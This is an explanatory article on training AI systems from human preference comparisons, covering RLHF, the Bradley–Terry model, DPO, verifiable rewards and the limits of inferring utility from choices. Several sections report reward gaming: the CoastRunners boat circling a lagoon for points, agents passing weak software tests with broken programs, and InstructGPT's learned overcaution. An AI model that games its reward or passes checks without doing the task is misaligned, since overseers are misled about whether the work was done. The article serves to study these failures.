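# Learning human utility from preference feedback: strengths and open challenges

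## What does it mean to learn utility from preference feedback?

Learning utility from preference feedback is a way of training AI systems. People compare two or more outputs and report which is better, a statistical model learns from their choices to give outputs a numerical score, and training pushes the system toward outputs that score well. The most common form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Researchers developed it on video games and simulated robots, and it became well known in late 2022, when OpenAI said it had used RLHF to train ChatGPT. RLHF is now one of several stages that turn a raw language model, which only continues text, into an assistant. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes three stages: imitation of example answers, training on preferences, and reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics, where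 a program can check the result.

Preference training covers cases where no program can check which answer is better. Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to get red wine out of a cotton shirt. Answer A gives four short steps. Answer B opens with two paragraphs on the chemistry of wine and then recommends a dry cleaner. Both are accurate, but A is more useful because this person needs the shirt tonight.

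"More useful" here refers to utility, a number for how good an outcome is for a person by that person's own standards. Nobody can observe this number directly, and nobody knows how to write a formula that computes it from the text of an answer. But a developer can show the person both answers and observe that they pick A. That choice is preference feedback, and the person who gives it is a labeller, whether a paid contractor or an ordinary user. The reward is a computed score that stands in for utility. The policy is the chatbot, viewed as a rule that gives each possible answer a probability. If A and B were the only possible answers, an untrained policy might produce each half the time, and training would aim to make A more likely.

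### The three steps of RLHF

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) divides the method into three steps: collecting feedback, fitting a reward model, and optimising the policy.

In the first step, the policy generates several answers to the same question and labellers compare them. For InstructGPT, the model that preceded ChatGPT, OpenAI had labellers rank four to nine answers at a time (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). This saves effort, because a ranking of four answers contains six pairwise comparisons and a ranking of nine contains 36.

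The second step produces the reward model, which takes a question and an answer and returns a single number. Developers usually build it from a language model by adding a small final layer that outputs a score instead of a next word. They train it so that its scores agree with the labellers' choices. InstructGPT's reward model was trained on about 33,000 prompts, by Lambert's count.

The third step doesn't involve the labellers. The policy writes answers to a fresh set of questions (about 31,000 prompts for InstructGPT), the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers use a reward model mainly because human judgments are expensive. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) point out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* that reinforcement learning can require hundreds or thousands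 of hours of experience, and that having a person judge all of it would be prohibitively expensive. A reward model can learn from a modest number of human judgments and then score as many outputs as training needs. Developers often repeat the process, collecting new comparisons of the updated policy's answers.

### From choices to scores: the Bradley–Terry model

Fitting a reward model requires some assumption about how utility leads to choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. It treats each choice as partly random: a labeller tends to pick the better answer, and does so more reliably when the difference is large. If u stands for utility, the probability of choosing A over B is

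P(A over B) = σ(β · [u(A) − u(B)]), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

The function σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The quantity β is the choice sharpness. At β = 0 the labeller is flipping a coin, and at a very high β the labeller almost never picks the worse answer. Choices alone reveal only the product of β and the utility difference, so a reward model learns the two together as one number, the reward r:

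P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

If A's reward is 1 higher than B's, the formula predicts that labellers will choose A 73% of the time. The prediction is 88% for a gap of 2 and 50% for no gap.

The prediction depends only on the gap between the two rewards. If A has a reward of 3 and B a reward of 2, adding 5 to both gives 8 and 7, and the predicted chance that A is preferred is still 73%. (Doubling both does change it, since the gap becomes 2.) The zero point of the scale is therefore arbitrary, and *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows that it can even differ from one question to the next. If an answer about wine stains has a reward of 8 and an answer about tax law has a reward of 3, that is no evidence that the person asking about wine stains got better help. Developers commonly shift the scores so that they average zero, but this convention adds no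 information about anyone's utility.

To fit the model, training computes a loss for every recorded comparison:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the labeller's choice. If the labeller chose A over B and the reward model scores A higher by 1, the loss is 0.31. If it scores the two equally, the loss is 0.69, and if it scores B higher by 1, the loss is 1.31. Training adjusts the reward model to reduce the average loss.

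The same loss determines how large the gap should be. If labellers choose A over B 73% of the time, the average loss is lowest at a gap of about 1. A wider gap would lower the loss on the 73% of choices that favour A but raise it by more on the other 27%. In practice a pair may appear in the data only once, so the reward model has to combine evidence from similar questions and answers. How well the learned gaps reflect utility depends on whether people choose in the way the formula assumes, which is open to doubt.

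### Training the policy without letting it stray

With a reward model in hand, the obvious next move is to train the policy for the highest possible reward. This tends to go wrong. The reward model learned from the kinds of answers the earlier policy wrote, and its scores are less trustworthy for text that looks very different. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, which is the policy as it stood before preference training:

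maximise: average reward − λ · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π is the policy being trained and π₀ is the reference policy. The KL divergence measures how far π is from π₀. It is the average of log[π(y)/π₀(y)] over answers y sampled from π, and it is zero when the two policies are identical. The weight λ sets how strongly training penalizes moving away from π₀. Many papers write this weight as β, but it is unrelated to the choice sharpness above.

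For a single question, the policy that does best on this objective has an exact formula:

π(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/λ) / Z

The formula multiplies each answer's reference probability by exp(reward/λ), then divides by Z, the sum of all these products, so that the results add up to 1. This policy is optimal because maximising the objective is the same as minimising the average of log[π(y)/π₀(y)] − r(y)/λ. That average equals the KL divergence between π and the policy in the formula, minus log Z. Since Z does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never below zero, the average is smallest when π matches the formula exactly.

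In the wine-stain example, a smaller λ shifts more probability to A, the response with the higher reward. Suppose the policy starts at 50/50, and A has a reward of 1 and B a reward of 0. With λ = 0.5, A's weight is 0.5 × exp(2), or about 3.69, and B's is 0.5. Rescaling the weights to sum to 1 gives A a probability of 88%. With λ = 0.1, the multiplier for A is exp(10), about 22,000, and its probability rises above 99.9%.

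The best policy at λ = 0.5 still gives the worse answer 12% of the time because the objective penalizes moving away from 50/50. A policy that stays at 50/50 scores 0.50. One that always answers A gets the full reward, but the penalty reduces its score to 0.65. The policy that answers A 88% of the time scores 0.72.

At λ = 1, the policy would produce A 73% of the time, the same rate at which labellers choose it. With a smaller λ, the policy would produce A more often than labellers choose it, so a moderate majority in the comparisons can become near-certainty in the output.

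We can't apply the formula directly to a real language model, because Z is a sum over every possible answer. Reinforcement learning instead approaches the solution by trial and error. The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm subtracts the penalty and raises or lowers the answer's probability accordingly. Early language models were usually trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which works but requires running several large models at once and generating new text throughout training.

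### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov and colleagues found a way around the reinforcement learning. Their method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), comes from reading the formula above in reverse. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(y) = λ · log[π(y)/π₀(y)] + λ · log Z

The term with Z is the same for both answers to a question, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. What remains can go straight into the Bradley–Terry loss:

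loss = −log σ(λ · log[π(chosen)/π₀(chosen)] − λ · log[π(rejected)/π₀(rejected)])

This loss uses only the probabilities that the policy and the reference policy give to answers already in the data, so training needs no separate reward model and no new answers from the policy. The reward is implicit in how far the policy has moved from the reference policy. In the example with λ = 0.5, A rose from 50% to 88%, a log ratio of 0.57, and B fell from 50% to 12%, a log ratio of −1.43. The difference is 2, and multiplying it by 0.5 gives the original reward gap of 1.

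In experiments on models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues reported that DPO matched or beat PPO on summarisation and single-turn dialogue. Developers have since used it in many models, including Meta's Llama 3. However, Lambert notes that DPO did slightly worse than reinforcement learning in several later comparisons. One likely reason is that it learns from a fixed set of answers, often written by earlier or different models. DPO also rewards only a wider margin between the two answers, so in practice the probability of the chosen answer often falls too, though by less than that of the rejected one.

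The theory is also disputed. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that DPO matches RLHF only if the reference policy does not favour the rejected answer too strongly. Suppose the reference policy gives the better answer 1% of the time and the worse one 99%. With a reward gap of 1 and λ = 0.5, the formula raises the better answer's probability to about 7%, so the policy improves but still gives the worse answer about 93% of the time.

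This concern is real, but it seems to apply to both RLHF and DPO. The algebra behind DPO holds for any reference policy, and Yang and colleagues accept that RLHF's best policy would also favour the worse answer here. They add that DPO's training signal can weaken before the policy has moved far enough. A falling DPO loss does not show developers that the policy now prefers the answers people chose.

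### Where the idea came from

The statistical methods are much older than the AI systems that use them. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed that each item in a comparison produces an impression that varies from one occasion to the next, and that a person picks whichever item makes the stronger impression at the time. This made it possible to place items on a numerical scale using only comparisons. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry's 1952 model does the same with the logistic curve. Christiano and colleagues note that chess ratings use a similar idea, in which the difference between two players' Elo points predicts how often one will beat the other. Meanwhile, economists had developed the theory of revealed preference, which holds that an observer can learn what people want from what they choose.

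Reinforcement learning researchers began using comparisons later. In the 2009 system TAMER, people scored an agent's actions as it acted. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trace the modern approach to two groups that independently introduced preference-based reinforcement learning in 2011. In this method, the agent learns its objective from judgments such as "this attempt was better than that one". In 2017, Christiano and colleagues applied the idea to deep neural networks by having people compare short video clips of an agent's behaviour. Researchers extended it to language models in 2019, and then to summarisation and following instructions. The name RLHF became common only during this work on language models, and some researchers still use it interchangeably with "preference-based reinforcement learning".

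### A map of the problems

By 2023 RLHF had become the main way to fine-tune leading language models, and Casper and colleagues catalogued its problems. They group the problems by the step in which they arise, with a further group for those that come from training the reward model and the policy together. They also classify each problem as tractable, meaning that better methods could address it within RLHF, or fundamental, meaning that overcoming it would take a method that is no longer a form of RLHF. The table counts the problems of each kind and gives an example.

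| Source of the problem | Tractable | Fundamental |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | 6, e.g. labellers make simple mistakes when short of time or attention | 4, e.g. people cannot judge performance on difficult tasks well |
| Reward model | 1: evaluating a reward model is difficult and expensive | 4, e.g. a single reward function cannot represent a diverse society |
| Policy | 4, e.g. reinforcement learning reduces the variety of outputs | 2, e.g. a policy can perform poorly in deployment even if its training rewards were correct |
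| Joint training | 2, e.g. errors in the reward model affect the data used to correct it | none |

The fundamental problems are most concentrated in the reward model, where they make up four of the five entries. This suggests that hiring more careful labellers would help but leave much of the difficulty in place. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that the line between tractable and fundamental problems is soft. For example, they class careless mistakes as tractable, even though no developer could eliminate them entirely. Their definition of RLHF requires a reward model, so it excludes DPO. But DPO learns from the same comparisons and makes the same Bradley–Terry assumption, so it still has the problems that start with the labellers.

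## What does it do better than a hand-written reward?

The main advantage of preference feedback is that nobody has to write the goal as a formula. Reinforcement learning trains a system to raise a number, which developers have usually taken from their own formula or a game's score. This works when the number tracks the goal closely, but otherwise training still raises the number and the resulting behaviour can be useless.

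### The boat that never finished the race

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a well-known case from the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most people would say the aim of the game is to finish the race quickly, ahead of the other boats. But the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress around the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect the aim well enough, and they trained an agent to raise it.

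Instead of completing the course, the agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to reach them just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track, but its average score was still 20% higher than that of human players.

The learning algorithm worked here, but the reward was faulty. DeepMind (2020) explains the case as a failure of reward shaping, which means rewarding an agent for steps toward a goal as well as for reaching it. Shaping makes a goal easier to learn, but it can also change which behaviour gets the most reward. Potential-based shaping is a known way to avoid this. The designer gives every position a number, such as the distance covered along the course, and rewards the agent only for changes in that number. If later rewards aren't discounted, a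 boat gains no net reward by circling back to where it started. In CoastRunners, the boat was rewarded for the same targets again on every lap.

This repair suits a racing game, where progress can be measured along the course. It is much harder to find an equivalent for a clear explanation or a good summary. One formula researchers have tried, ROUGE, scores a summary by how many words and phrases it shares with one that a person wrote. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, checked how often ROUGE agreed with labellers about which of two summaries was better. It agreed about 57% of the time on summaries from a model that had learned by imitation, but only about 50% of the time, no better than chance, on summaries from the researchers' better models. This is a serious flaw in a training objective, because ROUGE became uninformative as the summaries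 improved.

### Writing, demonstrating and judging

Instead of writing a reward, a person can demonstrate the task and have the system imitate them. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) gives the example of ALVINN, a self-driving system from 1988. Its designers had it copy human drivers because good driving is hard to express as a reward. OpenAI also suggested demonstrations as one remedy for the boat race, since nearly everyone who plays the game tries to finish the course.

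Demonstration requires more of the person, though. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) points out that a demonstrator has to know how to do the task, and that a system which only imitates can't do much better than the person it copies. Some tasks are nearly impossible to demonstrate, such as controlling a robot whose body is nothing like a human one.

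To judge attempts, a person only has to tell a better one from a worse one. For example, to demonstrate a backflip with a simulated one-legged robot, they would have to choose the force at each joint many times a second. To write a reward for the flip, they would have to define a good one in terms of angles, heights and speeds, without leaving a loophole like the lagoon. To judge, they watch two short clips and pick the one that looks more like a backflip. Early in training neither clip will show one, but the robot may lean back a little further in one of them, which is enough to choose. The robot learns the movement from these choices, so the person never needs to know how it works.

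The same holds for writing. In *Lecture 8* of a course on the subject, Lambert shows two short poems about an optimistic goldfish and asks which is better. Most readers could answer, including many who couldn't write either poem. Lambert argues that people and models can reliably pick the better of two answers long before they can produce it.

Unlike learning from demonstrations, learning from preferences requires the system to first happen upon behavior worth preferring. Ibarz and colleagues compared the approaches on nine Atari games. In most of the runs, a program generated the preference labels from the game's score. Preferences alone produced no progress in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where an agent must take many correct steps before anything good happens. Combining demonstrations with preferences worked better. With about 1,000 comparisons, it beat pure imitation in seven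 of the nine games and exceeded human performance in Pong and Enduro. Adding demonstrations also typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance.

### The 2017 experiments

Much of the evidence that human judgments can replace a hand-written reward goes back to Christiano and colleagues. They took eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games that already had a reward, hid the reward from the agent, and measured how much performance suffered when the agent learned only from people's comparisons. In the Atari games, they also blacked out the on-screen score so that the agent couldn't read it.

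Labellers saw two clips, each one to two seconds long, and chose the better one, called a tie, or said they couldn't tell. An average answer took them three to five seconds. The reward model gave a reward to each moment of behaviour, and the total over a clip took the place of a single answer's reward in the Bradley–Terry model. The researchers also assumed that labellers answer at random 10% of the time, which changes the formula to

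P(clip 1 over clip 2) = 0.9 · σ(R₁ − R₂) + 0.05

where R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards of the two clips. The predicted probability can then never leave the range from 5% to 95%. Without this change, the model would treat a mistaken answer about two very different clips as almost impossible, and a single slip of the finger could distort the rewards.

The labellers still had to be told the goal, in ordinary language. For the one-legged robot, the instructions told them to prefer the clip in which the robot's centre moved further to the right, and to use height as the tiebreaker. For the Atari games, labellers first had to play the game for five minutes. These tests show that a few sentences of instruction and a person's visual judgement can replace program code, but they don't show labellers discovering what they want as they go.

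On the robotics tasks, training with 700 human comparisons per task came close to matching the results of training on the true reward, although progress was less stable. The Atari games took 5,500 comparisons each. Each comparison showed two clips of 25 time steps, so people saw at most 275,000 of the 50 million steps each agent trained for, or about 0.6%, and the reward model scored the rest.

Results on the Atari games were more mixed. The researchers also ran the method with synthetic labels, which a program generated from the true score, to separate the method's limits from human error.

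| Game | Result compared with training on the game's score |
|---|---|
| BeamRider, Pong | Synthetic labels matched it or came close, with only 3,300 comparisons |
| Seaquest, Q*bert | Synthetic labels came near it but learned more slowly; with human labels the agent never got past the first level of Q*bert |
| Space Invaders, Breakout | Synthetic labels brought large improvements but never matched it |
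| Enduro | Human labels beat it |

Human labels usually did about as well as synthetic ones or slightly worse. In many games, they performed about as well as a set of synthetic labels 40% smaller. Christiano and colleagues suggest labeller errors, inconsistency between labellers and an uneven rate of labelling as possible reasons for the gap. They also suspect that short clips of Q*bert are confusing to watch.

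More surprisingly, human feedback beat the true reward in some cases. One was Enduro, a driving game that gives points for passing other cars. An agent that moves at random rarely passes any, so it gets little to learn from, but labellers tended to reward any progress toward passing a car. Another was a four-legged robot called Ant. Labellers were instructed to prefer clips in which it stood upright, and their feedback worked better than synthetic labels, even though the hand-written reward already included a bonus for staying upright. In both cases people did the kind of reward shaping that went wrong in CoastRunners, but they did it while watching the results.

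People can also shape rewards badly. In the later study by Ibarz and colleagues, human labels led to clearly worse performance than synthetic ones in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. Labellers had favoured clips where the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction, and the agent got stuck repeating those movements without making progress. The 2017 comparisons also support only limited conclusions, because each result with human labels comes from a single training run and one of the researchers supplied the labels for two of the robotics tasks.

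The method is most useful for behaviour that has no reward. Christiano and colleagues judged the comparisons for three such behaviours themselves. The one-legged robot learned to do backflips one after another, landing upright each time, from 900 comparisons made in less than an hour. A two-legged robot learned to move forward on one leg from 800 comparisons. An agent in Enduro learned to keep level with other cars instead of passing them from about 1,300, though changes in the scenery confused it. No score exists for any of these behaviours, so people have to judge the results from the videos.

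### Why the feedback had to keep coming

Christiano and colleagues also tried collecting all the comparisons at the start of training, which worked much worse. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, so the two sides repeated the same rally indefinitely.

It helps to collect labels throughout training because the clips change as the agent improves. An untrained Pong player misses nearly every ball, so the reward model learns a lot from early comparisons about losing points and very little about winning them. An agent trained on that reward model takes this part of the goal to an extreme, keeping the ball in play in endless rallies without scoring. If people keep labelling, they soon see clips of these rallies and can prefer clips in which the agent scores.

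Ibarz and colleagues found the same problem even with fully trained reward models. They froze reward models from successful runs and trained new agents on them from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the learned reward kept rising while the real score collapsed. They saw lasting failures of this kind only when the reward model was frozen. Learned rewards therefore have loopholes too, but unlike with a written reward, a person who notices one can close it by answering a few more questions. The later discussion of optimisation pressure returns to how far this holds for language models, where flaws are harder to see than in a video game.

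### From summaries to instructions

Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to summarising Reddit posts. They collected nearly 65,000 comparisons and trained models of 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters. Labellers preferred the smaller model's summaries 61% of the time over those that Reddit users had written for their own posts. For a model ten times its size, trained only to imitate such summaries, the figure was 43%. Learning from judgments therefore produced summaries that labellers preferred to the human ones the model had started from, which imitation alone is unlikely to achieve.

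Part of this gain came from the trained models writing longer summaries, which labellers tend to like because they cover more of the post. After a correction for length, labellers still preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries to the human ones about 65% of the time, about five points lower than without the correction. Length accounted for about a third of the model's lead over the imitation model of the same size.

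The skill also carried over to news articles, which the models had not been trained on. The 6.7-billion-parameter model did almost as well as a model of the same size trained on news summaries, though its summaries were about half as long. It also came close to the news dataset's reference summaries, but these are a weak baseline, since labellers preferred the first three sentences of an article to its reference summary.

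In 2022, InstructGPT extended the approach from one task to almost anything a user might type. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that labellers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When both models had 175 billion parameters, labellers preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples of how to follow instructions. Labellers who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. Training the largest version took less than 2% of the computing needed to train GPT-3.

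On tasks where the answer should use only information in the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It also followed instructions about computer code and sometimes instructions in other languages, although more than 96% of its training data was in English. OpenAI gave examples of this but no success rate, and the model often replied in English to a question in another language.

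The model still made simple mistakes. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it accepted the premise and offered several theories. When asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that there were too many factors to predict the outcome. The researchers suspected that it had learned this excessive caution from preference training, because they had told labellers to reward humility about what the model doesn't know.

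These results suggest that judgments teach more than demonstrations, but neither study is conclusive. Labellers preferred InstructGPT 73% of the time over a 175-billion-parameter model trained only on demonstrations. But InstructGPT had learned from both the demonstrations and a large set of rankings, so more human effort went into it. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge a similar imbalance. Their comparisons took thousands of hours of labelling, and they were unable to spend the same effort on high-quality demonstrations to see how well a model trained on those would do.

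### Where a program can check the answer

Hand-written rewards have come back into use since InstructGPT. In mathematics and programming, developers now often skip the reward model and have a program score each answer, a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the main areas where it works: mathematics (where software such as Lean can check a proof), code (which can be run against tests), factual questions with an answer in a database, and games with a winner. According to *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), such rewards have become the dominant way to strengthen mathematical and logical reasoning.

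*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, advises developers to make a task checkable by a program whenever possible. It notes that a program returns the same score every time, instantly and at almost no cost. A learned reward is only an approximation, and the policy can find its flaws.

But the CoastRunners score was also exact, instant and free. A proof checker is a good reward because passing the check and reaching the goal are nearly the same thing. A proof that Lean accepts is a valid proof of the statement as written, so the remaining risk is that someone wrote the wrong statement. Software tests are looser because they try a program on a limited number of inputs. An agent can pass them with a broken program, much as the CoastRunners boat scored points without finishing the race. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* names exploiting weak tests as the way this kind of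 training can still fail.

Many requests have no answer that a program can check. Nobody can write a test for whether a condolence letter has the right tone, for example. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57% of the prompts that OpenAI collected for InstructGPT, while classification and question answering accounted for about 18%. A single system can use checkable rewards for some tasks and learned rewards for others. *Cross-Domain Hybrid OPD for Generalizable Search Agents* (2026) describes one that uses exact matching for many mathematical problems, test cases for code, and a Bradley–Terry reward model for answers to search questions. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) reports that the developers of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 began with checkable rewards and used example answers and preferences in the final stages to improve its language.

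Developers have also tried to extend checking to open-ended tasks by writing rubrics, which break quality down into explicit criteria, such as whether an answer mentions a drug's side effects. An AI judge then marks each criterion. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) used this approach to train a model in creative writing without new human labels. People preferred the trained model's writing to the original model's 70.5% of the time. Like human feedback, the method relies on a judge, in this case a model, being able to assess a story better than it can write one.

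A rubric is still a partly hand-written reward, so it can go wrong in the same way as one written entirely by hand. In an experiment on research questions, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found that rubric training made answers more complete but much more repetitive. One AI judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, preferred the trained model's answers in 262 of 300 pairs. At most 1% of those preferred answers passed a test for redundancy, compared with 35–42% for the untrained model. A second AI judge did not rate the extra material as worth the length. Whether the training helped depends on which judge is closer to what readers want, and finding that out requires asking readers.

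### What preference training can leave unchanged

Preference training has clearly made models more helpful, but how much it shapes their positions on contested questions is less clear. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked these positions throughout the training of Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At regular intervals, they asked each model 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, and GPT-4o classified each answer as supporting, neutral or opposed.

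Most of the change in the models' stances came in the first stage of training, when they learned to imitate example answers. When one Llama model was trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, its probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration quickly rose by 0.38. Training the same model on Alpaca, a synthetic set of instructions, made it more supportive of immigration instead, though neither dataset was designed to teach a view on the subject.

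Bhatia and colleagues next applied preference training on two widely used datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, and concluded that it changed little. That is fair for some of their results, such as those on abortion, where the probability of a supportive answer rose by 0.05 to 0.11 after training on UltraFeedback, depending on the algorithm. It fits the climate change results less well. There, the probability rose by only 0.01 with DPO, but by 0.20 with PPO and 0.27 with SimPO, a relative of DPO that doesn't use a reference policy.

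They attribute the small changes to the data, in which the chosen and rejected answers usually take similar positions and differ mainly in length, tone or style. A model can learn from a comparison only what distinguishes the two answers, so a labeller who picks the clearer of two neutral answers about immigration reveals nothing about which policy they favour.

To test this, the researchers built a dataset of 9,453 prompts, each with one answer for a position and one against it. When the supportive answer was always preferred, DPO raised the 3-billion-parameter Llama model's support on immigration by 0.53. When the opposing answer was preferred, the model moved only part of the way towards opposition. PPO hardly shifted the model in either direction, which the researchers attribute to the KL penalty keeping it close to the reference policy. The model moved further when the penalty weight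 λ was smaller.

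## How much of a person's utility can comparisons reveal?

This section sets aside disagreement between people and changes in preferences over time. Even knowing how one person would choose between every pair of answers doesn't fully determine their utility.

### What choices leave open

Choices reveal only the product of β and the utility difference. If someone picks A over B 88% of the time, their utilities could be 1 and 0 with β = 2, or 2 and 0 with β = 1. In the second case, they care twice as much about the difference but choose less carefully. More comparisons can't distinguish these cases, because doubling every utility and halving β leaves every prediction unchanged.

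This ambiguity does little harm in training. The best policy depends on reward divided by λ, and developers choose λ, so doubling both the rewards and λ gives the same policy. The relative sizes of the gaps matter more, such as whether A's lead over B is larger than B's lead over C.

The Bradley–Terry model infers the gap in utility between two answers from how often a person picks one over the other. If someone picks A over B 73% of the time and B over C 98% of the time, the model estimates the gaps at about 1 and 4. But a person who never errs picks the better answer every time, so their choices reveal only a ranking. Utilities of 10, 9 and 0 for A, B and C fit those choices as well as 10, 1 and 0 do.

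An unreliable labeller can therefore be more informative than a perfect one, as Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues prove in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022). They caution that the result depends heavily on the exact form of the errors and on seeing each pair many times. If errors follow a normal curve, as in the usual version of Thurstone's model, instead of a logistic one, the same percentages make the second gap 3.4 times the first instead of 4 times. Most pairs in a real dataset appear only once, so much of the apparent strength of preference comes from the assumed curve.

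### Measuring strength with gambles

Economists have another way to measure strength of preference, which works even for someone who never errs. Set the utility of the best answer, A, to 1 and that of the worst, C, to 0. Then offer a choice between B for certain and a gamble that gives A with probability p and C otherwise. Raise p until the person is indifferent. At that point

u(B) = p · u(A) + (1 − p) · u(C) = p

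Someone who is indifferent at p = 0.9 thinks B is nearly as good as A, while someone who is indifferent at p = 0.1 thinks B is barely better than C. Both rank the answers in the same order.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that this works if a person's preferences satisfy four axioms. The person can compare any two gambles; their preferences don't form a cycle; for any option between the best and the worst, some mixture of those two is exactly as good; and mixing two gambles with the same third one doesn't reverse the preference between them. The preferences then determine the person's utilities except for the zero point and the unit.

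Real people often break the last axiom. In a case devised by the economist Maurice Allais, many people prefer a guaranteed one million to a gamble with a 10% chance of five million, an 89% chance of one million and a 1% chance of nothing, but also prefer a 10% chance of five million to an 11% chance of one million. No set of utilities fits both choices. Developers also normally show labellers finished answers rather than lotteries over answers, so ordinary preference data lacks the information that choices between lotteries would provide.

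### When the missing information changes the best policy

Skalse and colleagues ask which differences between reward functions affect what a system should do. Let R₁ be the true reward and R₂ a learned one. The two have the same best policies exactly when every situation s can be given a value Ψ(s) such that

average of [R₂(s, a, s′) + γ · Ψ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

with equality only for the actions a that were best under R₁. Here s′ is the situation that follows, and γ is the discount on later rewards. In other words, R₂ can differ from R₁ in many ways as long as the same actions come out best once their consequences count. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number passes this test, and so does the potential-based shaping described earlier.

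Most kinds of data leave open only harmless differences of this sort, provided the system will act in the environment where it learned the reward. The main exception is error-free comparisons when outcomes depend on chance. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives an example. A safe action has a reward of 0, while a risky action has an even chance of a win or a loss, and the loss has a reward of −10. The risky action is better if the win is worth 11, because its average reward is then 0.5, but worse if the win is worth 9, because the average is then −0.5. A person who compares the outcomes without error ranks them win, safe, loss in both cases, so the developer can't tell from the comparisons which action is better.

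The zero point can matter too. Suppose an agent loses 1 point for every step it takes to reach a goal. Adding 2 to the reward for every step turns the penalty into a bonus, so the best policy is to avoid the goal forever. But if the labeller compares clips of equal length, the addition raises both totals by the same amount, so the two reward functions predict the same choices. Knox and colleagues found that reward learning failed badly in tasks of this kind unless they corrected for the shift. Chatbot training avoids the problem when the reward model scores each complete answer once.

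A learned reward may also fail when the environment changes. Suppose an action leads to X half the time and to Y otherwise. The action is worth 2 on average if the rewards are 4 for X and 0 for Y, or if they are 2 for each. An expert would act the same way in both cases, so watching the expert can't distinguish them. But if the action always leads to X in a new environment, it is worth 4 in the first case and 2 in the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that a reward learned from expert behaviour may be essentially arbitrary wherever the new environment behaves differently. Noisy comparisons do better because labellers can judge X and Y separately, but these comparisons still give no information about events that couldn't happen during training.

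### Do people judge results or decisions?

All of this assumes that the developer knows what people are judging. Christiano and colleagues assumed that labellers prefer the clip with the higher total reward. Knox and colleagues argue that people look at the quality of the decisions instead, which they measure by regret. When the outcome of each action is certain,

regret = V(start) − [reward during the clip + V(end)]

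where V is the total reward that the best possible behaviour would collect from that point on. Regret is zero if every action in the clip was the best available.

Suppose a goal is five steps away and each step gives a reward of −1. One clip shows an agent taking two steps toward the goal, and another shows it taking two steps away. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the standard model predicts an even split. The first agent has no regret, since −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. The second ends seven steps away, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. With β = 1, the regret model predicts that people will prefer the first clip 98% of the time, which seems closer to what they would do.

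Knox and colleagues tested this by having people compare routes in a simple delivery game. Regret predicted their choices better than total reward did, and the rewards learned from those choices under the regret model tended to produce better policies. They also proved that, with unlimited data, choices based on regret identify the best policies even if the person never errs. In the gamble above, someone who judges by regret approves of the risky action whenever it was the right bet, even if it loses. But the model assumes people can recognise the best behaviour, which is less plausible for tasks they don't understand well.

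If people judge by regret but a developer assumes they judge by total reward, the developer ends up with a measure of how far each action falls short of the best one and mistakes it for the reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines the consequences of this error. Much of the difference between regret and total reward disappears when labellers judge a chatbot one answer at a time, but it could return for agents that work through many steps.

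People's judgements also depend on how the developer asks for them. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) taught participants the true reward in a similar game and then varied what they saw. Showing each route's total reward made choices fit the total-reward model better, and showing its regret made them fit the regret model better, though nobody told participants to use the numbers. Training people to apply either rule also worked within the same game, but only the total-reward training carried over to a new one. The researchers suspect that learning to judge by regret was too tiring. Besides choosing a model that fits how people judge, developers can therefore design the question to fit their model, but a poorly matched question can distort the learned reward even when the labeller knows exactly what they want.

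### Separating goals from mistakes

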